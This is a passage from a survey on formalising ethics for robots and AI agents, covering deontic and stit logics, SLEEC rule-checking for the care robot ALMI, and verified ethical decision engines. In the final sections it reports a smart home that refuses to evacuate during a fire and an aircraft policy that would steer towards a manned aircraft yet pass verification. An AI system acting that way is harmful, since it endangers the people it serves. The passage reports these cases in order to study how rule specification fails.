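| The robot ought to clear the corridor in time | O(clear) |
| It ought to be that if the robot clears in time, it doesn't hold the lift, which would keep others waiting | O(clear → NOT hold) |
| If the robot doesn't clear in time, it ought to hold the lift | NOT clear → O(hold) |
| The robot doesn't clear in time | NOT clear |

The four sentences can all be true together, but the four formulas are inconsistent. The first two formulas imply O(NOT hold), because in every ideal world the robot clears the corridor in time and so leaves the lift alone. The last two imply O(hold), and the logic does not allow both obligations.

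Simple repairs don't work. If we drop the ban on conflicting obligations, O(hold) and O(NOT hold) together still imply that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. If we rewrite the third formula as O(NOT clear → hold), the contradiction disappears, but the new formula follows from O(clear) alone. So does O(NOT clear → ram her chair), because a conditional is true in every world where its "if" part is false.

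Carmo and Jones proposed a more elaborate solution in 2002. They write O(B/A) for "B ought to be, wherever A is a settled fact". They distinguish ideal obligations, which depend on what would be possible if the agents had decided differently, from actual obligations, which depend on what is still possible given their decisions. Once it is settled that the robot will be late, it ideally ought to clear the corridor and leave the lift alone, and it actually ought to hold the lift, but these obligations don't contradict each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of the two kinds should guide action, and suggests that there is only one kind of obligation, in force at different times.

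Timing is enough for the corridor, where the robot must clear the way until the deadline and hold the lift afterwards. It doesn't help when both duties apply at once. If robots must not carry acid indoors, and any robot that does carry acid must keep it sealed, the second duty applies while the first is still in force.

*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) builds repair into a language for contracts between two parties. One clause can name another as its reparation, which takes effect when a party breaks the first. In the paper's example, two robots must lift a package together, and one that fails to help gets a second chance. The contract counts as violated only if the reparation fails too. "Either clear the corridor or hold the lift" has the same weakness. But the logic also assigns blame for each violation and counts how many each party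 has caused, so a designer can distinguish a robot that broke the rule ten times and made amends from one that never broke it. The paper also gives a model-checking algorithm, whose running time can grow exponentially with the length of the contract.

### Duties to a particular person

The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld treated a duty and a claim as the same relation, described from each party's side. If the robot has a duty to the wheelchair user to clear the corridor, she has a claim against the robot that it do so. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, write both as $O_b[b]p$, "b ought to see to it that p". This formula has a term for the agent who bears the duty but none for the person who holds the claim.

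Rong and Ding acknowledge that $O_{ba}$ would be more faithful to Hohfeld, where $a$ is the person whom $b$ wrongs, or may have to compensate, if $b$ fails in the duty. They leave out $a$ because it would serve no purpose without rules for combining what $b$ owes to different people into what $b$ ought to do overall, and they leave finding reasonable rules to another paper. The difficulty of comparing one person's interests with another's therefore arises again, even in a logic that does not represent welfare.

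*Conflicting Obligations in Multi-agent Deontic Logic* (2006) includes a beneficiary in its formulas, which have the form "group G ought to see to it that p in the interest of group F". But acting in someone's interest is not quite the same as owing them something. If a hospital promises a nurse that its robot will bring a patient's medicine, the medicine is for the patient, but the hospital also owes its delivery to the nurse. Kharraz and colleagues come closer to expressing a duty owed to someone with their treatment of permission, in which the other party must let the wheelchair user pass if she has permission and tries to.

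Rong and Ding's logic is more useful on timing because it has operators for "next" and "until", so it can express a borrower's duty to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid. It can also express a power to create duties. If the wheelchair user has a call button, she can press it now so that the robot ought to clear the corridor at the next step. The duty cannot begin sooner, because the logic fixes what everyone ought to do at a given step before anyone acts in that step. Rong and Ding prove that the logic is decidable, so a program can work out whether any given formula holds in all the logic's models.

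### Obligation as the best available choice

The brackets in $[b]p$ come from stit logic, named after "seeing to it that". A stit model is a tree of moments, points where the future may still go different ways. A history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's available choices divide the histories passing through that moment into groups. The agent picks a group by acting, but other agents and chance determine which history in the group comes about. The agent sees to it that $p$ if $p$ is true in every history of the group it picks.

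*Agency and obligation* (Horty, 1996) uses such models to define what an agent ought to do. One choice dominates another if its results are at least as good whatever everyone else does, and better in at least one case. Roughly, an agent ought to see to it that p if every undominated choice guarantees p.

Suppose the robot can pull into the bay or stay in the corridor, and the wheelchair user can come through or turn back. As before, an on-time delivery is worth 10 points and a late one 5, and pulling into the bay makes the robot late. In the second pair of columns, the robot loses 6 points if it blocks her.

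| | Delivery only: she comes | Delivery only: she turns back | Counting her: she comes | Counting her: she turns back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull into the bay | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

If only the delivery counts, staying dominates, so the robot ought to see to it that everything staying guarantees happens, including that it is in the corridor when she arrives. If her interests count too, choosing the bay is better if she comes, and staying is better if she turns back. Neither choice dominates, so the robot is not obliged to do either. Increasing the penalty does not change this as long as she might turn back.

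The example also shows why Horty separates what an agent ought to do from what ought to be. When her interests count, the best history is the one where the robot stays and she turns back. That doesn't mean the robot ought to stay, because it cannot choose what she does.

Expected values give an answer when no option dominates. If she comes with probability $p$, staying is worth $10 - 6p$ on average, so the robot ought to pull into the bay when $p$ is above 5/6. In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) builds a logic that uses expected values and tests it on the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft against a flood. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. No option dominates another, but blocking neither saves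 nine miners for certain, while blocking either shaft saves five on average, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

Cignarale assigns equal probability to every situation that an agent can't rule out. In the corridor, this would make $p$ one half, so the robot would have a duty to move only if the penalty for blocking her exceeded 10. The logic also uses a single scale of desirability for all agents, so it can't represent a dispute about how much her delay matters.

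Stit logic can also make "ought implies can" precise, and *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) formalises ten versions of it. In Horty's theory, an agent is obliged to bring something about only if one of its choices would guarantee it. So a robot that needs three steps to leave the corridor has no obligation to clear it within two, although the temporal formula will still be violated. A designer who wants to hold the robot to a duty has to find an earlier one, such as not entering the corridor while someone is near the door.

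A stricter version also requires that the agent be able to guarantee the opposite. Oddly, this means that if a runtime enforcer makes it impossible for the robot to block the corridor, the robot no longer has a duty not to block it.

### From a reward to an obligation

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply stit logic to learning agents by unrolling a Markov decision process into a stit model. The initial state becomes the first moment, each available action becomes a choice, and each possible next state becomes a later moment. A state that the agent visits twice becomes two moments. The translation ranks choices by expected value, so a choice is optimal in the stit model exactly when the action is optimal in the decision process. The agent is then obliged to bring about p if p holds whenever it follows the optimal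 policy.

Taken literally, this means that the obligation takes account of the wheelchair user only if the reward already does. A robot that earns points only for deliveries has an optimal policy that blocks the corridor, so it is obliged to block the corridor and meets its obligation by doing so.

Makarova and Abbas avoid this result by separating the reward for the agent's mission from an implicit "deontic" reward, which the agent would maximise by meeting its obligations. They point out that deciding which histories the deontic reward should favour may require a logical statement of the norm, which the reward was supposed to supply. In practice, the designer supplies the norm as a formula in a temporal logic with probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.85, the robot avoids the hazard until it reaches the goal". Their main theorem doesn't use the part of the theory specific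 to stit. Any regard for others comes from whoever wrote the formula, as it did with the corridor rule.

The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest mission reward among those that satisfy the formula:

1. It starts from a policy that satisfies the formula.
2. In each state, it calculates how probable success would be if the agent took a given action once and then followed the current policy.
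3. It discards actions whose probability falls below the threshold in the formula, and switches to the best remaining action if this increases the expected reward.
4. It stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

They tried the algorithm on two small problems. In one with four states, it improved the policy's value from 69.98 to 71.05, the best possible. In the other, a six-state problem about a robot crossing a grid, it stopped at 26.03, although the best policy was worth 78.71. The best policy differed from the one it found in two states, and neither change helped on its own. Occasional random choices can help the algorithm get past such points. With the hazard formula above, it found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at its most successful setting.

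Makarova and Abbas give a proof that, without random choices, the algorithm always ends with a policy that satisfies the formula and that no single permitted change would improve. The proof has a gap, because the algorithm tests each action from the state where the agent takes it, while the formula applies from the initial state. Suppose the robot must clear the corridor in time with probability at least 0.9. Under its current policy, it reaches the middle cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. From the middle cell it always succeeds, so the policy exactly meets the requirement. A more rewarding action in the middle cell succeeds with probability 0.9, so it passes the test. But switching to it lowers the overall probability to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which breaks the rule. This didn't happen in the examples above, and recalculating the probability from the initial state before accepting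 a change would prevent it.

### A principle about everyone's rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive regard for others from the nature of agency. His Principle of Generic Consistency requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of the people its actions affect, as well as its own. He called these rights generic because an agent needs freedom and well-being whatever its purposes are. His argument runs roughly as follows:

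1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
4. Every other agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has this right.

András Kornai proposed in 2014 that the principle could limit what a very capable AI does. An AI that recognised itself and humans as agents would contradict itself if it denied their rights.

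Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). They used Carmo and Jones's logic, with an addition for statements about "I". In their definition, a person has a right to something if it ought to be that nobody interferes with their having it. They published a fuller account in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), where they report that a laptop can check the whole proof in under a second.

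The proof assistant verified that the conclusion follows from the axioms. A companion program found a small model in which all the axioms are true, so they are consistent. Neither result shows that the axioms are true of actual agents. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they don't aim to defend Gewirth's theory. To make the argument valid, they had to add premises that he left unstated.

| Added premise | Possible objection |
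|---|---|
| Whatever is necessarily good for an agent ought to be, if it is possible | My needing something may give me a reason to pursue it without giving you a reason to allow it |
| Whatever ought to be also ought to be possible | This is fairly mild, and has the same form as one of van Berkel and Lyon's ten versions |
| Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is not possible | If a storm or a broken lift makes something impossible, nobody need have interfered |

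The objection to the first premise is the most serious, because that premise moves the argument from what one agent values to what ought to be. The obligation operator does not mark whose obligation it is, so a critic who accepts that I ought, for my own sake, to secure my freedom cannot deny in this logic that others ought to leave it alone.

As Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised it, the first premise is also much stronger than it looks. It makes any possible state of affairs obligatory on condition that the state is necessarily good for a given individual. In Carmo and Jones's logic, a conditional obligation can hold only if its condition can be true. "Necessarily good" here means good in every context, so the condition is true either everywhere or nowhere. The premise therefore implies that every possible state of affairs is necessarily good for everyone. Another axiom states that people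 can lack freedom and well-being, so the steps that give every agent a right to freedom and well-being also give every agent a right to lack them. The consistency check didn't expose this because the logic allows conflicting obligations.

The published proof depends on this side effect, because it derives the claim that something is good for the agent from the added premise rather than from the assumption that the agent is acting for a purpose. Restricting the premise to things that are in fact necessarily good for the agent would apparently fix this. The proof would then rely on Gewirth's assumption about purposes, as he intended, and the right to freedom and well-being would still seem to follow.

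The third premise would need a different repair. It equates interference with impossibility, so a right against interference becomes a demand that freedom and well-being be possible, whatever threatens them. This erases the difference between not harming people and protecting them from harm. Stit logic could define interference as something an agent's choice brings about. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) lists a stit version as future work and warns that such logics can require infinite models.

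Even if the proof were repaired, most of the corridor robot's specification would remain to be written. The axioms treat freedom and well-being as a single undefined property, so somebody would still have to decide whether a ten-second wait at the door reduces it.

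## How are people's norms turned into rules that can be checked?

In the SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) approach, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users work together to turn principles such as autonomy and privacy into concrete rules for a particular machine. Software then checks the rules for mistakes. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) explain the process in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, using the example of ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. ALMI fetches ingredients for a pasta dish, announces mealtimes, and can call for help if its user falls or a smoke alarm sounds.

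### From a principle to a rule

For the rule about falls, the engineers start by listing what the robot can do, which includes detecting a person on the floor and calling emergency support. The group then asks which principles these capabilities affect. A call may protect the user from harm, but it conflicts with her autonomy if she doesn't want it. A robot can't test for "autonomy", so the group uses a proxy, something concrete that stands in for the principle, in this case whether she assents to the call. The robot therefore also needs to be able to recognise her spoken answer.

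By default, the robot must call within four minutes of a fall. In the formal language this is:

when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

If she doesn't assent, it must not call for four minutes. The group adds this exception to the end of the rule:

unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

HumanOnFloor is the trigger, CallEmergencySupport is the response, and humanAssents is a "measure", a value the robot can look up. A rule can have several "unless" exceptions, and an "otherwise" clause can provide a fallback for a missed deadline.

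The corridor rule can also be written in this language: `when PersonWaiting and corridorBlocked then ClearCorridor within 10 seconds otherwise HoldLift within 60 seconds`. But the robot also fulfils the rule by carrying out the fallback, so the rule has the same loophole as "either clear the corridor or hold the lift".

*Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) requires every prohibition to have a time limit, so that no rule disables an action permanently. The ALMI rule therefore only delays a call that the user has refused. After four minutes, it neither requires the call nor forbids it.

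### A conflict between two rules

Another ALMI rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the user falls and refuses a call, and the alarm sounds one minute later, the smoke rule requires a call by minute three but the fall rule forbids one until minute four. The robot must then break one of the rules.

Getir Yaman and colleagues find this conflict by checking rules in pairs. Their method translates each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for describing which sequences of events may occur, where an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. The software runs the two rules side by side and lets a shared event occur only if both rules allow it. A model checker then searches for a point where the pair gets stuck, for instance because a required action is due but forbidden, and reports the events that led there.

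A similar search finds redundant rules. A rule is redundant if another rule already excludes everything it excludes. For example, if a drone must sound an alarm within two seconds of starting its camera, a second rule that it must sound the alarm at some point after starting the camera adds nothing.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the ALMI conflict by cutting the ban on calling from four minutes to one. This works if the fall comes first, because the ban then always ends before the smoke rule's deadline, but it can fail if the alarm comes first. Suppose a minute and a half has passed since the alarm and the robot has not yet called, which the smoke rule permits. If the user then falls and refuses a call, the ban covers the half minute left before the deadline, so the two rules still conflict. The shorter ban also gives less weight to her refusal.

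Adding an exception for smoke to the fall rule would deal with this second case. But the robot checks a rule's measures when that rule's trigger occurs, so the exception would not help if the alarm sounded after the fall. The rules therefore need both changes. Calinescu and colleagues sensibly give the smoke rule priority in their sketch of the finished robot, but the written rules don't include this priority.

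### Checking all the rules together

Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a robot must call a relative within two minutes after its user falls or, if it doesn't, call emergency support within the next two minutes. A second rule forbids calls to relatives for ten minutes after a fall at night, and a third forbids calls to emergency support for ten minutes after a fall if the user doesn't assent. When the user falls at night and doesn't assent, the robot can obey any two of these rules, but not all three.

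*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that examines the whole set of rules. It translates the rules into a logic that can describe events and their times, then uses a solver to check whether any sequence of events meets certain conditions. For example, a rule is redundant if the tool shows that no sequence can break it while obeying all the others. The tool also checks the rules against two lists that the group writes: purposes the robot must still be able to achieve, and "concerns", which are bad outcomes the rules should prevent.

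The purpose check exposes a serious mistake in ALMI's fall rule. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule treats her like someone who has refused. Calinescu and colleagues say that the robot can then never call for help. This slightly overstates the problem, because the ban ends after four minutes. But the rule still forbids the call when it is most urgent and never requires it later. Their revised rule applies the ban only if she is responsive, so the robot must be able to ask "Are you okay?" and check for a response.

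Feng, Townsend and colleagues tested the tool on 233 rules from nine case studies, including a robot that helps people dress, a drone that looks for tree diseases, and ALMI, which had the most rules (39). The tool analysed each case in less than a minute.

| Problem | What it means | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a violation | 0 |
| Situational conflict | Triggering the rule leads to a violation in some situations | 20 |
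| Redundancy | The other rules already imply this one | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent the system from achieving a purpose | 2 |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something the group wanted to prevent | 38 |

The groups dismissed six further warnings as spurious. These figures add up to 68 genuine problems, but the paper's abstract gives 62, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 for what appears to be the same set of rules. By the detailed count, more than half of the problems were gaps in the rules, and the most common fix was to add a rule. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the groups had already reviewed their rules by hand.

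The tool can prove that a set of rules has no vacuous conflicts, but it can miss situational conflicts. It looks only for cases where a rule's response is already blocked when the rule is triggered, and some conflicts become unavoidable without meeting that condition.

### What "unless" means

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the rules into ordinary propositional logic, so that a robot can use standard software to work out what it ought to do. Their example is a care robot that must open the curtains when the user asks. If she is undressed, it must refuse and explain why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it must open them. They read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens if B is true. The rule then becomes three statements:

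- If she asks and is dressed, the robot must open the curtains.
- If she asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, it must keep them closed and explain why.
- If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, it must open them.

Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of such rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This may matter little in practice, since Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a typical agent to have tens of rules. A bigger limitation is that the translation has no deadlines, so it can't express the conflict between the fall rule and the smoke rule. It also treats "must open" and "must not open" as two unrelated statements, so a solver will accept both at once unless someone adds that they are incompatible.

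The two translations can also give the same rule different requirements. Under one of Getir Yaman and colleagues' rules, when a firefighting drone's camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must go home, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees. If it is 40 degrees and nobody is nearby, the drone doesn't have to do anything under their semantics, because the last applicable exception takes precedence. In the main translation of Troquard and colleagues, the drone must still sound the alarm, because the exception for heat only modifies the exception for people. They mention the other reading as an alternative. The English sentence allows both, so the people who wrote the rule would have to say which one they meant.

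### Checking a robot against the rules

Once the rules are consistent, the robot's control software still has to be checked against them. The engineers describe the software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP. For every sequence of events the resulting model can produce, the model checker ignores the events that the rule doesn't mention and checks that the rule allows the remaining sequence, given the same values of the measures.

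Calinescu and colleagues describe an ALMI design in which the robot finishes its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker returns a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and two more to call, so the design fails the original fall rule, which allows four minutes.

The check can also reveal a conflict between the rules and an ordinary engineering requirement. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' model of the dressing robot, the design satisfied three of four rules but not the fourth, which required the robot to wait up to two minutes for the user to agree to another attempt before it called support. The designer had separately required a call within one minute of a fall, and both situations could arise at once. The rules were consistent with each other, so checking them alone could not have revealed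 the conflict.

### Degrees of distress

The curtain rule depends on whether the user is "highly distressed", which is rarely a clear yes or no. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The robot measures the user's blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and works out how far each reading counts as low, medium or high. It does the same for her age, using the categories young, middle-aged and old. A table assigns each combination a distress level of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The robot averages these levels, giving more weight to the combinations that fit her best. In the paper's example the result is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even if she is undressed.

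They treat clothing similarly. Each garment has a score that reflects the user's preferences, and she counts as dressed if the total reaches her threshold. One sock and a hat score 0.23 against a threshold of 0.8, so she counts as undressed.

The rule's conditions now have degrees, but its decision is still yes or no, so a user who scores 0.59 gets a different answer from one who scores 0.61. The threshold is also hard to justify. Assadi and Inverardi say that high distress dominates above 0.6, but their formula can give a score of 0.635 when medium distress has 55 per cent of the weight and high distress has 45 per cent. The method does make the meaning of "highly distressed" explicit, so others can dispute it, for example by objecting that a fever or a brisk walk can raise the same readings. Assadi and Inverardi report no tests with real users.

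### Help from language models

People without technical training struggle to read a model checker's output. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, had a language model explain each conflict in plain English and suggest two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each worked on two sets of rules containing deliberate mistakes. Both groups fixed all four problems within the 25-minute limit when they had the language model, but only two of four without it. Participants found the suggestions helpful but said some had incorrect syntax. A problem counted as solved once the checker stopped reporting it, which doesn't show that the new rule still served the original principle.

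Language models can also supply common sense that the checkers lack. A checker treats the names of events as meaningless labels, so it detects no conflict if a low battery requires a robot both to mute its notifications and to send the user a warning. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 which events exclude or imply each other, and it identified this conflict. It also tended to report relations that didn't exist, so they added a program that removes contradictory answers and asked the people who wrote the rules to review the rest.

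Other researchers have used language models to propose the requirements themselves. In *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025), models suggested ethical requirements that people had not mentioned in 30-minute interviews. For a system that detects fake reviews, a single model added seven requirements that a team of models did not, but three were irrelevant. For a sign-language translator, the team added twelve that the single model did not, all relevant. Current models are considerably stronger and would probably make fewer mistakes, but researchers would still need to ask people what they care about, because a model can only offer a plausible list of what that might be.

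### Who is consulted

People's interests enter a SLEEC project's rules mainly through those who help write them. In the study of 233 rules, those people were eight of the paper's co-authors: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. Four of them wrote ALMI's rules. Feng, Townsend and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and say they kept this group separate from the tool's developers. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona had helped define ALMI's tasks, but the paper doesn't list any users among those who wrote the rules.

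Some affected people may have nobody to speak for them. The smoke rule affects ALMI's neighbours, and how readily the robot calls an ambulance affects anyone else who needs one. The tool can test only concerns that have been written down, so the 38 gaps it found were gaps by the groups' own standards. A delivery company that consulted only its customers could write rules that pass every check but never mention a wheelchair user in a corridor. Calinescu and colleagues recommend consulting a representative selection of stakeholders, including users, with input from community groups and the public. They also start from laws and human-rights principles, which protect people who were not consulted. These are good safeguards, but no check in the process tests whether someone has been left out.

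A consistent set of rules doesn't show that the people consulted all agreed, because one side may have given way. The tools can at least reveal disagreements. In one case, a warning led to a detailed discussion of whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health.

Calinescu and colleagues accept that stakeholders may never reach a consensus and that no agent can satisfy every value at once. They call for better methods of deliberation and for criteria for deciding when a set of rules is good enough. If the disagreement can't be resolved, they would cancel the project, which they regard as a "positive outcome". Cancelling prevents a robot from violating people's norms, but it also harms people the robot would have helped, such as a person who falls at home and has no robot to call for help. It also lets anyone who refuses to compromise block the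 project.

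## What can be proved about an agent before it acts?

The model checker in the ALMI project compared a robot's planned responses with its rules. Other robots, which have no planned responses, predict what each available action would do to the people nearby and then choose one, so verification must check the choice. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an early verification of this kind, small enough to follow from start to finish.

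### A robot that simulates its options

One system that has been verified is a "consequence engine", a program that intercepts a robot's decisions before they reach the motors. Alan Winfield and colleagues built one in 2014 for a robot that shares a space with a hole and people walking towards the hole. Before each move, the engine simulates every action open to the robot and predicts what would happen to everyone. One suggested scale scores each outcome 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If all the actions are equally safe for the human, the robot may continue its task. Otherwise it must take the action that is least bad for the human, even if that means bumping into them.

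The experiment used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, as both the robot and the humans. An e-puck steers away from obstacles, so the robot could turn a "human" back by driving towards it. With one human heading for the hole, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. The outcome depended largely on which human moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both.

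The program on the e-pucks combined danger and progress towards the goal in one weighted sum. As Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, recount, the verification involved converting this sum into logical comparisons. The new engine filters the actions by priority, with humans first:

1. For each action, it adds up the scores of the predicted outcomes for humans and keeps the actions with the lowest total.
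2. Among these, it does the same for the robot.
3. From whatever is left, the robot takes the action that brings it closest to its goal.

Suppose a human is about to step into the hole. The distances below are invented.

| Action | Score for the human | Score for the robot | Distance left to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the goal | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Get in the human's way | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 5 |

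Only getting in the way survives the first step, and no amount of progress towards the goal can bring the other actions back.

### What the model checker proved

The proof applies to the rewritten engine, a prototype built in less than a week, and not to the program that ran on the e-pucks. The model checker, AJPF, runs the agent's own program and follows every possible path through it, so nobody has to write a separate model.

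Dennis and colleagues first placed the engine in a simulated world, which had to be finite. They used a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre and the robot and two humans along one side. The robot could reach any square in one step if the straight line to it avoided the hole. At each step, each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell, because sometimes one did. It did prove the weaker property that if the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to human 1, then human 1 never falls. The same property held for human 2. A belief is an entry in the agent's data and may be wrong.

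Dennis and colleagues then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They found that Human 1 never fell and Human 2 fell with probability 0.71875.

The robot's first move caused this. At the start, neither human was close enough to the hole to count as in danger, so the engine treated every safe move as equally good for them. It therefore chose by the rule about distance, which sent the robot to the far corner. By the time both humans were in danger, the hole lay between the robot and human 2. The property proved for human 2 still holds in these cases, because it applies only when there is a safe path, and there wasn't one.

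| | Physical robots | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human stays out of the hole | about 58% | 100% |
| Both stay out | 9% | about 28% |

The two columns shouldn't be read as two measurements of the same engine, because the grid robot could cross the whole arena in one step and the grid humans dawdled, while the e-pucks drove steadily towards the hole.

In a separate check, Dennis and colleagues removed the grid and tested the engine's choices alone. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with a predicted outcome that could be any combination of the human falling, the human colliding, the robot falling and the robot colliding. This gave 16 possible outcomes per action and 65,536 cases in total. In every case, the engine selected an action predicted to put a human in the hole only when all the alternatives were predicted to do the same. It selected an action predicted to put the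 robot in the hole only when each alternative was predicted to do the same or harm a human.

This check allowed at most one human fall and one human collision per action. The engine is also meant to handle groups by adding up the scores of everyone in them, and the property can fail in those cases. With the suggested scores, three collisions score 12 and one fall scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three.

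### A correct choice with a bad result

In the grid, the engine worked as its designers intended and never chose an action that it predicted would be worse for the humans than some alternative, but Human 2 still fell 72 per cent of the time. Proving that an agent follows its decision rule therefore does not prove that other people will be safe, even inside the model, where every prediction uses the right map and there are no faulty sensors.

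The gap here comes from looking only one action ahead. Driving to the corner harmed nobody, but it left the robot with no good option two moves later. Dennis and colleagues list this among the engine's limits. They also note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among the safe squares equally far from the hole. Human 2's chances therefore depended on how the robot chose among those squares, which nobody had thought of as an ethical matter.

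In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues applied the approach to real robots. Their system can propose its own interventions rather than only vetting the controller's, and it logs its reasoning for later inspection. As a test code, they used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and self-protection third. The model checker tried every way two or three candidate tasks could compare under these laws. It showed, for example, that the robot chose a task that broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second.

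Bremner and colleagues write that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but one can show that it acts "for the right reasons". If a robot with a verified decision module injures someone, investigators can therefore concentrate on its predictions and its priorities. The verification does not protect people from bad predictions, which are as dangerous to them as bad rules.

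### Choosing the least bad plan

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes ETHAN, a programming language for agents that must choose when every option is bad. The paper's example agent flies an uncrewed aircraft and normally uses plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the aviation equivalent of a highway code. If those plans run out or fail, the agent requests others from a route planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns that plan might violate.

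An ethical policy ranks concerns by seriousness, with higher ranks for more serious violations. To compare two plans, the agent sets aside the concerns that both violate and prefers the plan whose worst remaining violation is less serious. If the worst remaining violations are equally serious, it prefers the plan with fewer violations. In one scenario, an aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land.

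| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst site because it is the only one with a concern of rank 5. The other two sites share the concerns ranked 4 and 2, but the site with power lines has two more, so the aircraft lands on the road.

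The formal check used another scenario, in which an intruder keeps flying at the aircraft whichever way it turns. AJPF explored every combination of plans succeeding and failing. Whenever the aircraft chose a plan that violated some concern, each untried alternative violated one at least as serious. The model had 54 states, and each property took 21 to 25 seconds to verify. In a 2021 talk, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis lists two further checks. One gave the agent unnamed plans with every possible combination of violations. The other varied which landing sites were available and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only when no field was available.

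*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the journal version, qualifies the result by stating that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs come from the planner's labels, which the researchers wrote by hand in the prototype. The labels record only whether a plan puts a concern at risk, not how likely the harm is, so a tiny chance of hitting a person ranks as worse than the certainty of wrecking a power line.

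A proof of this kind works just as well for a policy that nobody wants. In a third scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The text of *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* ranks hitting a manned aircraft as the most serious violation and damaging the agent's own aircraft as the least serious, so the agent turns left into the runway lights. The paper's program listing reverses the four ranks, presumably by mistake. Under the paper's rule for comparing plans, an agent running that listing would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. It would still pass the check, because its policy ranks the alternatives as worse.

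### Testing the priorities

Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that having the people affected approve a policy first isn't enough. Their example is a smart home system that would not evacuate the building during a fire.

The home followed the principle of double effect, from Catholic theology. It permits an action with bad side effects if the good outweighs the bad, but never the use of a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use energy, and gave people being safe a value of 10. At night, people could leave only if they could see, and they could see only if the lights were on. The home ruled out the evacuation because it used a bad effect, turning on the lights, as the means to escape.

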